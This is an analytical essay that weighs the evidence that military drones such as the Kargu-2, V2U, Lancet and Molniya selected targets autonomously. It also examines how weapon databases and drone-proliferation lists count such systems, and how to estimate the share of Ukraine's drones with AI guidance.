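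Because of the word "or", those two sentences don't establish which weapon hit which convoy. "Without requiring" describes a drone that can work offline, but such a drone may still have been in contact with its operator. The passage gives no date, place or victim for any attack by a Kargu-2, and cites no flight record or code.

The panel also wrote of "significant casualties", referring to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. Many readers took the phrase to mean people, and The Verge's article applied it to Haftar's troops.

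Specialists disagreed about how much to infer from the report. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to find their targets. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, replied that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but "we don't necessarily know if it was". He pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were also used in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute any death to a particular weapon. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point, notes that the report does not say for certain that such systems killed anyone.

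STM, the drone's manufacturer, advertised on-board machine-learning algorithms that could respond to fixed or moving targets, "vehicle, person etc." After the UN report came out, however, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacked autonomously. According to The EurAsian Times, which cites Nikkei Asia, he said that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike. İsmail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejected the report. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he argues that such an attack was impossible because the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order.

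Demir's argument is about rules, which don't show what a crew did on a particular day. It also concerns Turkish forces, while the panel described an offensive by Libyan forces with Turkish advisers. STM's denial is more specific, but the company was defending its own product at a time when its government was accused of breaking an embargo. The panel's allegation is no better supported, since TurDef notes that it came from people whose names the panel withheld.

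The Kargu-2 may therefore have chosen its own targets in combat, but nobody has confirmed that it did.

### The V2U, 2025

The V2U is a small Russian fixed-wing drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms. The case that it is autonomous depends on a part that disappeared.

In May 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, described a new Russian drone that matches the V2U. Euromaidan Press' *New Russian AI drones outsmart Ukraine's electronic warfare* (2025) reported that it carried a camera, an Nvidia Jetson computer to process video and a laser rangefinder, and that operators controlled it over the mobile phone network. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), published in early June, relayed reports that the drone detected, classified and selected targets itself and needed no operator to authorise the strike. These descriptions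 could both be correct, because a drone can have a phone connection and still attack without waiting for an answer. An outside observer couldn't tell whether an operator was using the connection to approve targets.

According to Bondar, the V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained such modems. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. Frontliner reports that one of the October interceptions happened on the Pokrovsk front in eastern Ukraine. The later drones still carried a computer and, reportedly, a trained recognition network, so they fit the bottom row of the table.

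Bondar treats the change as a clear move towards fully autonomous operation, which is the most natural reading. But Bondar doesn't say how many wrecks were examined from either period, so it is unclear whether Russia stopped fitting modems altogether or made two versions at the same time. A reconnaissance version of the V2U also carries extra batteries and a parachute instead of a warhead, so the type name doesn't show that a given drone was a weapon.

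In the reported group attack of May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled above it and then attacked together. Bondar takes this as a sign that the drones selected targets and made decisions as a group.

The timing weakens that inference. V2Us recovered in the two months after the attack still had modems, so the seven drones probably had them too, and an operator could have redirected them. People on the ground can see drones circling, but they would need the plan to know that the drones had departed from it, and Bondar doesn't explain how anyone got the plan. The attack is therefore weaker evidence of autonomy than a V2U found without a modem.

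The drones fly in groups of six or seven, at staggered heights, with different markings painted on their wings. Beskrestnov had seen six with differently coloured wings on 18 May 2025. The Institute for the Study of War presented the colours as a way for the drones to recognise one another, but Bondar writes that this interpretation "remains inferential and cannot be confirmed with certainty". The paint could also help Russian crews tell their drones apart on video. Bondar states with less hedging that when air defences shoot one drone down, the others take evasive action and then regroup, but this is also an interpretation, based on flight paths.

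The overall judgement is cautious as well. Bondar writes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone.

Accounts also differ on whether the V2U's software classifies what it detects. The Institute for the Study of War reports that it classifies targets. Bondar reports that it uses YOLOv5, an openly available network, to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", that is, without assigning them to categories. YOLO networks normally label every object they find. If the V2U's version does, its labels would be the most important thing to publish, because they would show whether the drone treats a person as a target.

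### The Lancet

The Lancet is a Russian loitering munition made by ZALA Aero. Claims that it is autonomous came mainly from the manufacturer's side, and people who studied the videos doubted them.

ZALA and Russian media say newer Lancets have better sensors and retrained neural networks that let the drone recognise targets more accurately and aim for weak points on a vehicle. ZALA also reported hits on fast-moving targets, including a Ukrainian Magura V7 naval drone. Bondar writes that features like these suggest supervised autonomy, in which software takes over once the attack has begun.

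Ukrainian technical specialists who spoke to CSIS studied footage of the Magura strike and doubted that software had flown the final approach. The manoeuvres looked to them more like an operator's direct control than an onboard algorithm's decisions. Reading a flight path is a matter of judgement, and they did not have the Lancet itself to examine. But Ukrainians have little reason to play down Russian technology, so their scepticism is somewhat more credible than a claim that the drone was highly advanced would have been.

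The Institute for the Study of War describes a video from late January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A pilot could make that mistake, but so could tracking software steering the drone, if it lost the patch of the image it was following and locked onto a similar one nearby. Soon afterwards, Western experts questioned the Lancet's level of automation and its ability to recognise objects.

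An operator's account helps explain why the two videos differ. In an interview that Bondar cites, a Lancet operator said he could switch on an aid called "Ira" during the final approach, and that it "takes over and does the job", even against moving armoured vehicles. If an operator can turn the aid on or off, software may have flown one attack and a person the other. Bondar found the name, spelled IRRA, in descriptions of ZALA's civilian drones, where it refers to a program that analyses video during inspections of pipelines and power infrastructure.

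Even if ZALA's strongest claims were true, people would still choose the Lancet's targets. Usually, a reconnaissance drone finds a target, staff at a ground station choose it, and the station sends the coordinates and a picture to the Lancet. Software that then aims at the weakest part of a tank only chooses where to hit a target that someone has already picked. The dispute is about the Lancet's approach to the target, so on the public evidence it is a drone with terminal guidance.

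### The Zaporizhzhia petrol station, 6 July 2026

The Molniya attack in Zaporizhzhia is the best documented of the four cases, mainly because examiners say they could tell from the drone's code what it was meant to attack. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), in the New York Times, is based on interviews with drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. The drone was flying towards the petrol station when it hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men.

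The Molniyas that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Their wrecks contained Jetson Orin modules, Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The modules and the missing antennas first made air-defence commanders suspect that the drones were choosing their own targets. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

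At that point the guess was only one possible explanation. Planners could have given the drones exact coordinates and used the computer to navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures, as some Ukrainian long-range drones do. Bondar told Kramer that the Nvidia module "is the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI, but a drone that used its computer only to navigate would carry the same module.

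Ukrainian officials said the module was unencrypted, so they could open the terrain pictures that kept the drone on course. They said they could also read which types of object it had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. If the officials read the code correctly, the drone belongs in the bottom row of the table, because it had no link but carried a computer and a list of object types.

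People and software each made part of the choice. Planners programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it was supposed to find an object by itself, most likely a propane tank. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it a "preprogrammed tool" that had learned in virtual reality to track specific objects.

The planners limited the damage to one site by choosing the petrol station as the target, but they left the software to choose what to hit there. This is partly comparable to picking an aim point on a tank, as ZALA claims the Lancet does. But customers, cars, pumps and fuel tanks stand close together at a petrol station, and who is likely to die depends on which of these the drone dives at.

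The drone also hit the wall before reaching a tank, so nobody saw what it had selected, and it may have crashed before selecting anything. The conclusion that the target was "most likely propane tanks" was inferred from the code and from other attacks, in which Russian drones went for pumps or tanks at petrol stations. The evidence that an autonomous weapon killed three people is therefore stronger than the evidence that it chose the object it was diving at.

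Ukrainian officials showed Kramer's team the debris of two other drones that had not exploded. The reporters photographed the modules inside, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins. The company called the module a consumer-grade product "sold to students, developers and startups" and said that it does not sell the module in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. Nvidia's confirmation covers the computers but not the software on them, and Meduza points out that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

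Two wrecks can support only a limited conclusion about the rest. If half of all the Molniyas sent to Zaporizhzhia had antennas, the chance that two wrecks picked at random would both lack them is

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

If each drone were an independent draw, six silent drones would be far less likely, about 1.6%. But drones that fly together probably come from the same batch, so they are weaker evidence than six independent drones would be.

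A warning posted before the deaths supports the Ukrainian account, because it can't have been written to explain them. On 3 July, three days earlier, Beskrestnov posted a picture of what he called the autonomous Molniya and wrote that Russia had begun to use it in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia. *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Kostenko, 2026), a report in a Ukrainian business newspaper, quotes his advice that drone detectors no longer help. Detectors listen for radio signals, and a drone without a transmitter sends none. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) carried the warning in English the same day. According to Meduza, Ukrainian investigators had also found wrecks with a camera, a computer and no antenna before 6 July, and Ukraine dates the Russian tests in the city to May.

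Later coverage makes the case look more widely confirmed than it is. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, stressed that the recognition code was readable. By October, the introduction to *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, stated that analysis of the debris had shown the drone chose its own target. All three appear to rest on the one Ukrainian examination. Meduza mentions no Russian reply, and none seems to have followed.

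### Who examines the wrecks, and which ones they find

Ukrainian specialists did most of the work on the V2U, the Lancet and the Molniya, and Ukraine is a party to the war. It has reasons to publicise Russian autonomous weapons, since foreign chips in the debris strengthen its case for tighter export controls. It also has reasons to get the analysis right, because its soldiers need to stop these drones, and reasons to keep some results secret. In his July warning, Beskrestnov said the military was working on countermeasures without publicity.

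Bondar tried to reduce this dependence by checking official documents and more than 150 Russian Telegram channels against interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign experts on the Russian military. That helps with questions such as how a drone developed, but the study still relies on the people who opened a V2U for what was inside it.

Russia examines Ukrainian drones in the same way. The New York Times saw two Russian intelligence reports on the Bumblebee, one of them based on a damaged drone collected near the front. That report praised the quality of the electronics and predicted that the technology would spread. Ukrainian wreck reports mostly can't cover Ukraine's own tests of self-targeting drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing such systems in Russian-occupied Crimea, where Russian forces would collect the debris. Most of what the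 public knows about Ukrainian autonomy therefore comes from Ukrainian officials and companies describing their own products.

Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that traces weapons, has helped examine downed Russian drones and found that Russia is adopting AI-enhanced models. But even an independent examiner depends on whichever side holds the ground where the drones fall for access to them.

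Wrecks are also an uneven sample of the drones that flew. Suppose that Russia sends 100 radio-steered drones and 100 self-targeting ones at a city. Jamming brings down 40 of the radio-steered drones more or less whole, and it has no effect on the others. A further 5 of each type arrive and fail to explode. Examiners then collect 45 radio-steered drones and 5 self-targeting ones, and the self-targeting share is

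5 ÷ (45 + 5) = 10%,

although half of the drones that flew were self-targeting. A bias in the other direction is just as easy to imagine, because examiners publish their findings about a strange new drone and rarely bother with the hundredth ordinary one.

The outside of a drone is a poor guide to its software. Russia builds large numbers of Molniyas, which are simple aircraft of foam and plywood. Older ones track a shape that an operator has locked onto, a reconnaissance version reportedly sends its video over Starlink satellites, and the ones in Zaporizhzhia had no communications link. Identifying a Molniya from a photograph of its wing therefore gives almost no information about who chose its target. A drone's name can also be unreliable, since the V2U changed category within about three months while keeping its name.

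Even a complete wreck of a Bumblebee might not show whether the drone chose its own target. In the attack that The New York Times followed, Lipa and his navigator chose the building. But LB.ua, citing the brigade in which both men served, reports that the drone's software can pick out a target from a stored set and that it works with or without a pilot. The last flights of two Bumblebees with identical parts and code could therefore belong in different rows of the table, and only the crews or a record of each flight could establish which row was right for each.

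## Counts of weapon types and of countries that have them

Researchers can't count the world's autonomous weapons by opening wrecks, so they make lists, mostly from public documents. Some lists have an entry for each type of weapon, and others have one for each country that owns a certain kind. Readers can mistake the length of a list for the number of autonomous weapons in the world or the number of countries with armed drones.

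### What gets a weapon onto a list

Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, compiled one of the largest lists during a one-year project at SIPRI. They recorded military machines, armed or unarmed, with at least one autonomous function, which could be as harmless as landing without a pilot. They concentrated on 12 countries that they counted among the largest arms producers. They left out loitering munitions that cannot stay up for more than half an hour, and guided munitions such as cruise missiles, which would have needed a separate study.

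Their evidence included company websites, press releases, industry guides, newspapers, interviews and YouTube videos. They looked for at least three independent sources on each system. Many systems were hard to verify, so they graded the reliability of the information they found. In their published tables, one asterisk marks conflicting information and two mark a lack of sources, but a total doesn't show which entries are uncertain.

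Watts and Bode used similar material for their catalogue of loitering munitions, and wrote "No Data Available" where they found nothing. They also drew on existing catalogues of weapons with autonomous features. Lists are therefore partly based on one another, and two may agree because their information comes from the same brochure.

Campaign groups include weapons in their lists more freely. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, says its research team, Automated Decision Research, monitors existing and announced weapons with features that "might be informative" about autonomy. The Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) says the institute's database, Autonomous Weapons Watch, covers weapons that companies are developing and selling. Either list can include a weapon before any soldier has used it.

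The lists also go out of date at different rates. Boulanin and Verbruggen's totals date from April 2017. Watts and Bode labelled their catalogue version 1 and asked readers for corrections, while Automated Decision Research keeps adding weapons to its list.

### From 381 systems to four

Of the 381 systems in the SIPRI dataset, 195 were unarmed and 175 were weapons. The researchers could not tell whether the other 11 were armed.

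Autonomy supported at least one step of targeting in 154 of the systems. In 50 of those, the software only advised a person, who decided whether to fire. In 31 more, Boulanin and Verbruggen could not establish whether the software could fire by itself. Another 24 were surveillance machines that passed on information about targets. That leaves the weapons that could attack without a person's direct involvement:

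154 − 50 − 31 − 24 = 49.

Most of the 49 protect ships, vehicles or bases from incoming missiles and shells. Their crews supervise them and use the autonomous mode only when an attack is too fast for a person to react. Loitering munitions were the only offensive weapons Boulanin and Verbruggen found that could search for and attack targets on their own. Four such models were operational, all of them Israeli: the Harpy, the Harpy NG, the Harop and the Orbiter 1K. The study's appendix also lists five cancelled models, so counting its rows gives nine.

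Even for those four, the entry describes what the weapon can do. The study's example of the Harop in combat is from Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, when Azerbaijan used it to hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers. The operators reportedly kept a person in the loop.

The count of 49 also depends on what "select" means in the Pentagon's definition. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, asked, "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" If detecting and tracking a target counts as selecting it, all 130 armed systems in the dataset's targeting group could qualify. If the software has to be able to attack alone, the count is 49, or up to 80 if all the unclear cases can do so.

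The dataset mostly describes an older generation of weapons. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found that developers used machine learning for target recognition only in experiments. Most of the software in service could recognise only large, distinct military objects, such as tanks, by comparing them with stored signatures. They found no weapon in service similar to a cheap drone with a trained recognition network on board, like the Russian V2U.

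The later lists are much shorter, largely because they cover less.

| List | Date | Entries | What an entry is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulanin and Verbruggen, SIPRI | April 2017 | 381 | A military system with any autonomous function, armed or unarmed |
| Watts and Bode | April 2023 | 24 | A loitering munition, whoever controls it |
| Automated Decision Research | End of 2023 | 25 | A weapon with some level of autonomy |
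| Autonomous Weapons Watch | August 2024 | No total in the guide | A weapon that the institute classes as autonomous |

The figure of 25 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *2023 Automated Decision Research year in summary* (2023), which makes clear that the team does not consider all 25 to be autonomous weapons. The total is close to Watts and Bode's 24 only by coincidence, because the two lists have different rules. The guide to Autonomous Weapons Watch names five manufacturers but gives no number of weapons. The six weapons on its cover, all from the database, include an uncrewed boat, so a total for the database would not be a count of drones.

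All three totals predate the V2U and the Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia. They can't be used to argue that such drones are rare.

### The same weapons on two lists

The table compares individual entries in Watts and Bode's catalogue with those in the SIPRI study's list of loitering munitions that can attack by themselves, to show why the totals differ.

| Weapon | SIPRI study, 2017 | Watts and Bode, 2023 |
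|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Israel) | Own entry, 6 users, loiters for 2 hours | Own entry, 5 users, flies for 9 hours |
| Harpy NG (Israel) | Own entry | A variant within the Harpy entry |
| Harop (Israel) | Own entry | Own entry |
| LOCAAS (United States) | Own entry, marked as cancelled | No entry |
| Switchblade 300 (United States) | No entry, because it loiters too briefly | Own entry |
| Chien Hsiang (Taiwan) | No entry, because the study did not cover Taiwan | Own entry, though not yet in service |

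Each list includes four of these six weapons, but only the Harpy and the Harop are on both. Two lists can therefore have the same total and still differ on most of the weapons.

Some of the differences come from rules about what counts as a separate type. An upgraded Harpy can reasonably be counted as a new weapon or as a variant of an old one. Other differences come from rules about whether to count weapons that were abandoned or not yet in service. One list includes the American LOCAAS, which never got beyond development, and the other includes the Chien Hsiang, which had not yet reached Taiwan's forces.

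The two Harpy entries also differ on the number of users and the flight time. Watts and Bode name five countries that use the weapon, whereas the SIPRI table gives six users without naming them, so a reader can't tell which country is missing. The flight times are further apart. Watts and Bode took their figure of nine hours from the website of the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, and the SIPRI study gives the same figure for the Harpy NG. The company was probably describing this new version under the old name, and Watts and Bode then gave its figure for the original.

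### How a maker's claim becomes an entry

Descriptions of autonomy reach the lists the same way the nine-hour figure did. In Watts and Bode's Harpy entry, the phrases "fully autonomous" and "Fire and Forget autonomous weapon" come from Israel Aerospace Industries' own web page. Watts and Bode attribute them to the company, and there is little to dispute in this case because the Harpy attacks radar signals that match its settings. Claims about other weapons are harder to check. For the Chien Hsiang, which its developer says resembles the Harpy only by coincidence, they rely on analysts who suggest that it could possibly operate without a person in the loop. Anyone who turns the catalogue into a yes-or-no count has to decide which answer to record for the Chien Hsiang.

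Companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate autonomy, because a weapon that finds its own targets sounds more advanced and can be sold as able to work when the enemy jams its radio link. Brochures usually describe what a weapon might do in its most capable mode, and researchers who rely on them cannot test the software. Automated Decision Research found that the extent of a weapon's autonomy was often unclear from the manufacturer's claims.

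Manufacturers also have reasons to play autonomy down. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the United States, Britain and Germany all began work on loitering munitions that could attack on their own, but none of these weapons got past development. The reasons included cost, technical problems and controversy over letting software choose targets. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon that it could not control at all times. A company that wants to sell to such a customer, or that faces an accusation, will stress the operator's role. STM advertised the Kargu-2's machine learning but, after the UN report on Libya, insisted that an operator pressed the button.

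A database records whichever statement its compilers found. The two biases may partly cancel out over a long list, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal, and they probably vary with the market and the year. Sometimes a company can truthfully say both that a product attacks by itself and that a person guides it. Israel Aerospace Industries' Mini Harpy reportedly attacks by itself when it homes in on a radar signal but needs a person's guidance when it uses its camera.

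Campaigners also have an incentive to say that the weapons are already in use, because that makes a treaty seem more urgent. The Future of Life Institute's *Real-Life Technologies that Prove Autonomous Weapons are Already Here* presents the Kargu-2 strike in Libya as the first documented use of an autonomous weapon in an operation, with no known humans in the loop. That goes further than the UN panel, which did not tie the drone to any particular attack. But another campaign group, Automated Decision Research, said at the end of 2023 that there were no verified reports of anyone using such weapons in a fully autonomous mode, and the Future of Life Institute said in its 2024 guide that independently verified accounts are limited.

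The lists of weapon types therefore mainly show what companies say they can build. At the end of 2023, the team's monitor had 25 entries, but on the strictest reading no weapon type had verified autonomous use.

### Countries with armed drones

Drone Wars UK, a British organisation that monitors military drones, keeps the best-known public list of countries with armed drones. Its *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) counted 26 countries in May 2022, though it was unclear whether four of them had operational drones. The February 2024 edition listed more than forty, according to the organisation's *Death on Delivery* page. The count had reached 48 by March 2025, according to its *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025).

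The newest edition of Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), dated November, lists 54 states, and eight more appear close to joining them. The total has more than doubled in four and a half years. Much of the rise comes from Turkey, which has supplied 24 countries with their first armed MALE drones since the beginning of 2021.

Governments rarely announce such purchases in full, so the compilers rely on scattered evidence. Djibouti showed two Bayraktar TB2s at an Independence Day parade. Nigeria's first armed drones came to light when photographs of a crashed one appeared on social media. Kosovo's prime minister announced his country's TB2s on Facebook. Press reports in 2021 suggested that Rwanda had a deal to buy TB2s, and in early 2024 a Dutch analyst published a satellite image of one at an airport. The Congolese army, which is fighting a Rwandan-backed armed group,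 later accused Rwanda of using one in an attack.

This method is good at detecting that a drone has arrived but worse at showing whether it is armed, whether it still works and who flies it. Belgium is among the 54, although its entry describes only surveillance flights and mentions no weapons. Taiwan is among the eight because its first two Reaper-type drones are understood to be unarmed. Spain's entry records a 2023 decision to buy missiles for its Reapers but not whether Spain has fitted them. Jordan has reportedly withdrawn its Chinese drones from service, and Ukraine's TB2s have hardly appeared since August 2022. It is unclear whether the armed drones in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan are operational.

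Compilers who accept every fact in the list could still count as few as 47 by removing all seven under stricter criteria, or as many as 62 by adding the eight that nearly qualify under looser ones.

It can also be unclear who operates the drones. Drone Wars UK thinks contractors probably fly the ones it lists at an airbase in eastern Libya. Satellite images in 2026 showed Turkish-made Akinci drones at a base in southern Egypt, but the drones may belong to Sudan's armed forces, which could be keeping them there for safety.

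The list covers large reusable drones, which crews generally fly by remote control, and leaves out one-way attack drones and loitering munitions, so it does not measure autonomy. A country whose whole arsenal was V2Us would not appear on it. According to the *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper*, from 2015, at least 30 countries had weapons with supervised autonomous modes, but these weapons defended bases and vehicles against attacks too sudden for a person to handle. The 30 is not a share of the 54, because one figure is for missile defences and the other is for drones.

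### What governments report to the United Nations

Drone Wars UK makes almost no use of the UN Register of Conventional Arms in its list, though an official register could replace some of this investigation. Only the entry for Saudi Arabia cites it. Turkey's 2021 report to the register recorded the export of three armed drones to Saudi Arabia, but Drone Wars UK could not tell which type they were.

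Readers can't tell what software a weapon runs from a count that omits the model. The register groups weapons into broad categories, none of which depends on how a weapon chooses its targets. Even the model name would help little when a drone has several modes or its software changes after delivery.

Reporting is voluntary, so a missing entry in the register can mean either that no transfer happened or that nobody reported one, and there is no way to tell which from the register alone. SIPRI notes that no binding treaty deals specifically with armed drones, so no treaty body can demand a declaration. Most exporters have customers who would rather not disclose their purchases, and some of those customers are at war.

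Governments can also dispute whether a transfer took place. In 2023 UN investigators asked Turkey about TB2s in Somalia, which was under sanctions. Turkey replied that it had sent the drones to its own base in Mogadishu for its own use against terrorism and had delivered none to the Somali authorities. By that account Turkey had no export to report, although the drones were taking part in Somalia's war.

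The register would omit most of the world's armed drones even if every government reported fully, because it excludes those that countries build for themselves.

### What one entry stands for

A country's entry on a list can reveal little about how many drones it has. Drone Wars UK, for example, lists Ukraine because of its TB2s, of which it ordered a few dozen and now seems to fly hardly any. Ukraine's FPV drones do not count towards inclusion, although its factories were making 4.5 million a year by 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

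A list of weapon types doesn't show how many of each weapon are in service. When Watts and Bode published their catalogue, its Chien Hsiang entry represented a plan to build 104 drones, while its Harpy entry represented the fleets of five countries. The SIPRI study lists LOCAAS, which never entered service.

The effect on any estimate of autonomy can be enormous. Suppose a list has ten types of drone. Nine of them choose their own targets and exist only as three prototypes each, while the tenth is remotely piloted and its maker has built 100,000. By type, 90% of the list is autonomous. By drone, the share is

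27 ÷ 100,027 ≈ 0.03%.

If nine types of drone were remotely piloted prototypes and a tenth was a mass-produced model that chose its own targets, 10% of the types but almost all of the drones would be autonomous.

Weapon types are even harder to count when the software comes separately from the drone. A cheap targeting module can give an ordinary FPV drone terminal guidance. A compiler could reasonably give the module one entry, an entry for every drone model it fits, or no entry because it is a component and not a weapon. An update to the module's software could then change what thousands of drones do without changing any entry in the list.

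## Estimates of how many drones are autonomous

Lists of weapon types leave out quantities, and the usual question about autonomous drones is how large a share of all armed drones they make up. That share is a fraction:

share = drones that meet a stated definition ÷ all armed drones made, ordered or launched in the same period.

No government appears to publish a count of its autonomous armed drones, under any definition of autonomy. Ukraine releases more figures about its drones than Russia does, but they cover only part of its total number of armed drones.

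### What Ukraine publishes

Most of Ukraine's drone buying is secret. OSW reports that the government's 2024 contracts for 1.6 million drones cost 114 billion hryvnias, of which only 15.4 billion went through Prozorro, the public tender system. The other 86% or so went through classified procedures, so outsiders can't check which of those drones came with guidance software.

Some official totals are in money. Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026) gives a figure of 333.6 billion hryvnias for the first half of 2026, twice the amount a year earlier, with FPV drones the largest share. Dividing by the average price from 2024 gives a number of drones:

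114 billion ÷ 1.6 million ≈ 71,000 hryvnias per drone (about $1,700)

333.6 billion ÷ 71,000 ≈ 4.7 million drones in six months.

That result is too unreliable to use. The average price mixes cheap FPV drones with long-range aircraft that cost many times more, and the mix has probably changed since 2024. The ministry can also adjust the value of contracts for cable-guided drones, because the price of optical fibre has been rising quickly. If the average price had doubled, the same money would buy about 2.3 million drones.

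The ministry's categories do not help with the top number either. A 2026 pilot project guarantees front-line units a minimum monthly supply of five kinds of drone: FPV drones (radio-controlled or fibre-optic), Mavic quadcopters, bombers, fixed-wing reconnaissance drones and light "middle-strike" drones, which attack targets well behind the front. An FPV drone whose software flies the last 500 metres would count as radio-controlled.

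The ministry could probably produce a better estimate than anyone outside it. Since March 2026 the General Staff has used combat data to draw up purchase lists that specify types and quantities, so officials know roughly how many drones of each model they order. Their count would still leave out the guidance modules that soldiers add to ordinary drones after delivery. Outsiders have to estimate the autonomous share from one think-tank estimate, a few orders for guidance kits, manufacturers' remarks and press reports of launches.

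### The 10,000 drones of 2024

The best-known estimate comes from the CSIS study of March 2025. It states that in 2024 Ukrainian forces "began purchasing 10,000 AI-enhanced drones", and compares this with the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine built that year. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.5%.

The wording describes only the start of a purchase, so it is unclear how many of the 10,000 drones arrived in 2024 or how many ever flew. In the study, "AI-enhanced" covers several functions, including navigation and target recognition, and people were still found to make the decisions to attack. The 0.5% is therefore the share of drones with some AI assistance, not the share that choose their own targets.

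Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, published the day the study came out, described the 10,000 as drones that "definitely used AI guidance", although the study's figure was for drones ordered. The article also included a caution from Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, that the actual total might be much higher, but anyone who copies only the percentage leaves that caution out.

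If the figure of 10,000 covers only complete drones that the military bought with the software already installed, it misses every guidance module that a unit or volunteer group bought separately. In that case, if all 10,000 drones arrived, the figure is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

The choice of denominator matters less, but it still changes the answer by a factor of almost two. The last row of the table uses a statement by Denys Shmyhal, then Ukraine's defence minister, in ArmyInform's *By the end of this year, the Armed Forces of Ukraine will* (2025). He expected 3 million FPV drones to be delivered in 2025, almost 2.5 times as many as in 2024, which implies about 1.2 million in 2024.

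| Bottom number for 2024 | Drones | Share if the top number is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All drones made, according to OSW | 2.2 million | 0.45% |
| All drones built, according to CSIS | Nearly 2 million | 0.5% |
| Drones under government contract, according to OSW | 1.6 million | 0.63% |
| FPV drones delivered, worked out from Shmyhal's statement | About 1.2 million | 0.83% |

The timing of the purchases could matter more. According to Breaking Defense, reports of AI-guided Ukrainian drones began to reappear only in the autumn of 2024. If Ukraine bought all 10,000 in the last three months of the year, and its factories built 500,000 drones in each quarter, the share for that quarter would be 2%, four times the annual figure. An annual average understates current use when a technology is spreading quickly.

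### From a share of drones to a share of hits

A small share of launches can produce a larger share of hits, because drones with terminal guidance hit more often. The CSIS success rates, 10–20% without the software and 70–80% with it, have midpoints of 15% and 75%. If f is the fraction of launched drones that have guidance, then

share of hits = (f × 0.75) ÷ (f × 0.75 + (1 − f) × 0.15).

With f = 0.5%, and assuming that Ukraine launched every drone, this comes to

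0.00375 ÷ (0.00375 + 0.14925) ≈ 2.45%.

If 10,000 drones were guided, they would score 7,500 hits, and the other 1,990,000 would score 298,500. The formula gives much bigger differences when more drones are guided.

| Share of launches with guidance | Share of hits |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 25% | 63% |
| 50% | 83% |

These results depend on the ratio between the two success rates, which is uncertain even within the CSIS study. The study describes guided strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed, but the midpoints of its two success-rate ranges give a ratio of 5, and the extremes give ratios from 3.5 to 8. At those extremes, 0.5% of launches would yield between 1.7% and 3.9% of hits.

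The 10–20% hit rate for ordinary drones may also be too low. OSW cites an estimate that the accuracy of Ukrainian drones rose from 30% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, when almost none of them had guidance. If piloted drones did hit 70% of the time, guided drones would have almost no advantage, and their 0.5% of launches would yield about 0.5% of hits. The estimates may differ because the 10–20% rate probably includes drones that crash on the way because of jamming, while the 70% rate may count only those that get close to the target. Cable-guided drones also make the rates harder to compare, since jamming doesn't affect them and they probably hit more often than radio-controlled ones.

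By the same formula, one widely read projection was too high. Breaking Defense reported Bondar's estimate that Ukraine's military wanted AI guidance in at least half the drones it bought in 2025, and concluded that this would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". At the CSIS midpoints, giving AI guidance to half of all drones raises the average success rate from about 15% to 45%, so the same number of launches would produce about three times as many hits. If Ukraine also doubled its launches, hits would rise about sixfold.

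### Ukraine's output and guidance kits in 2025

Ukraine's military received a record 3 million FPV drones in 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (2025). ArmyInform reports that the ministry's procurement agency supplied 2.4 million and that units received another 200,000 through DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace that opened at the end of July. The remaining 400,000 may have come from foreign partners, volunteers or other parts of the government.

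Other totals for the same year differ because they count different things. OSW expected production of more than 4.5 million drones of all types, including over 2 million FPV drones, while Reuters reported that Kyiv planned to buy 4.5 million FPV drones alone. Neither figure is the number of drones the army received. Long-range drones add little to any of these totals, since at the rate of about 300 a day that Militarnyi reported in August 2026, Ukraine would make about 110,000 in a year.

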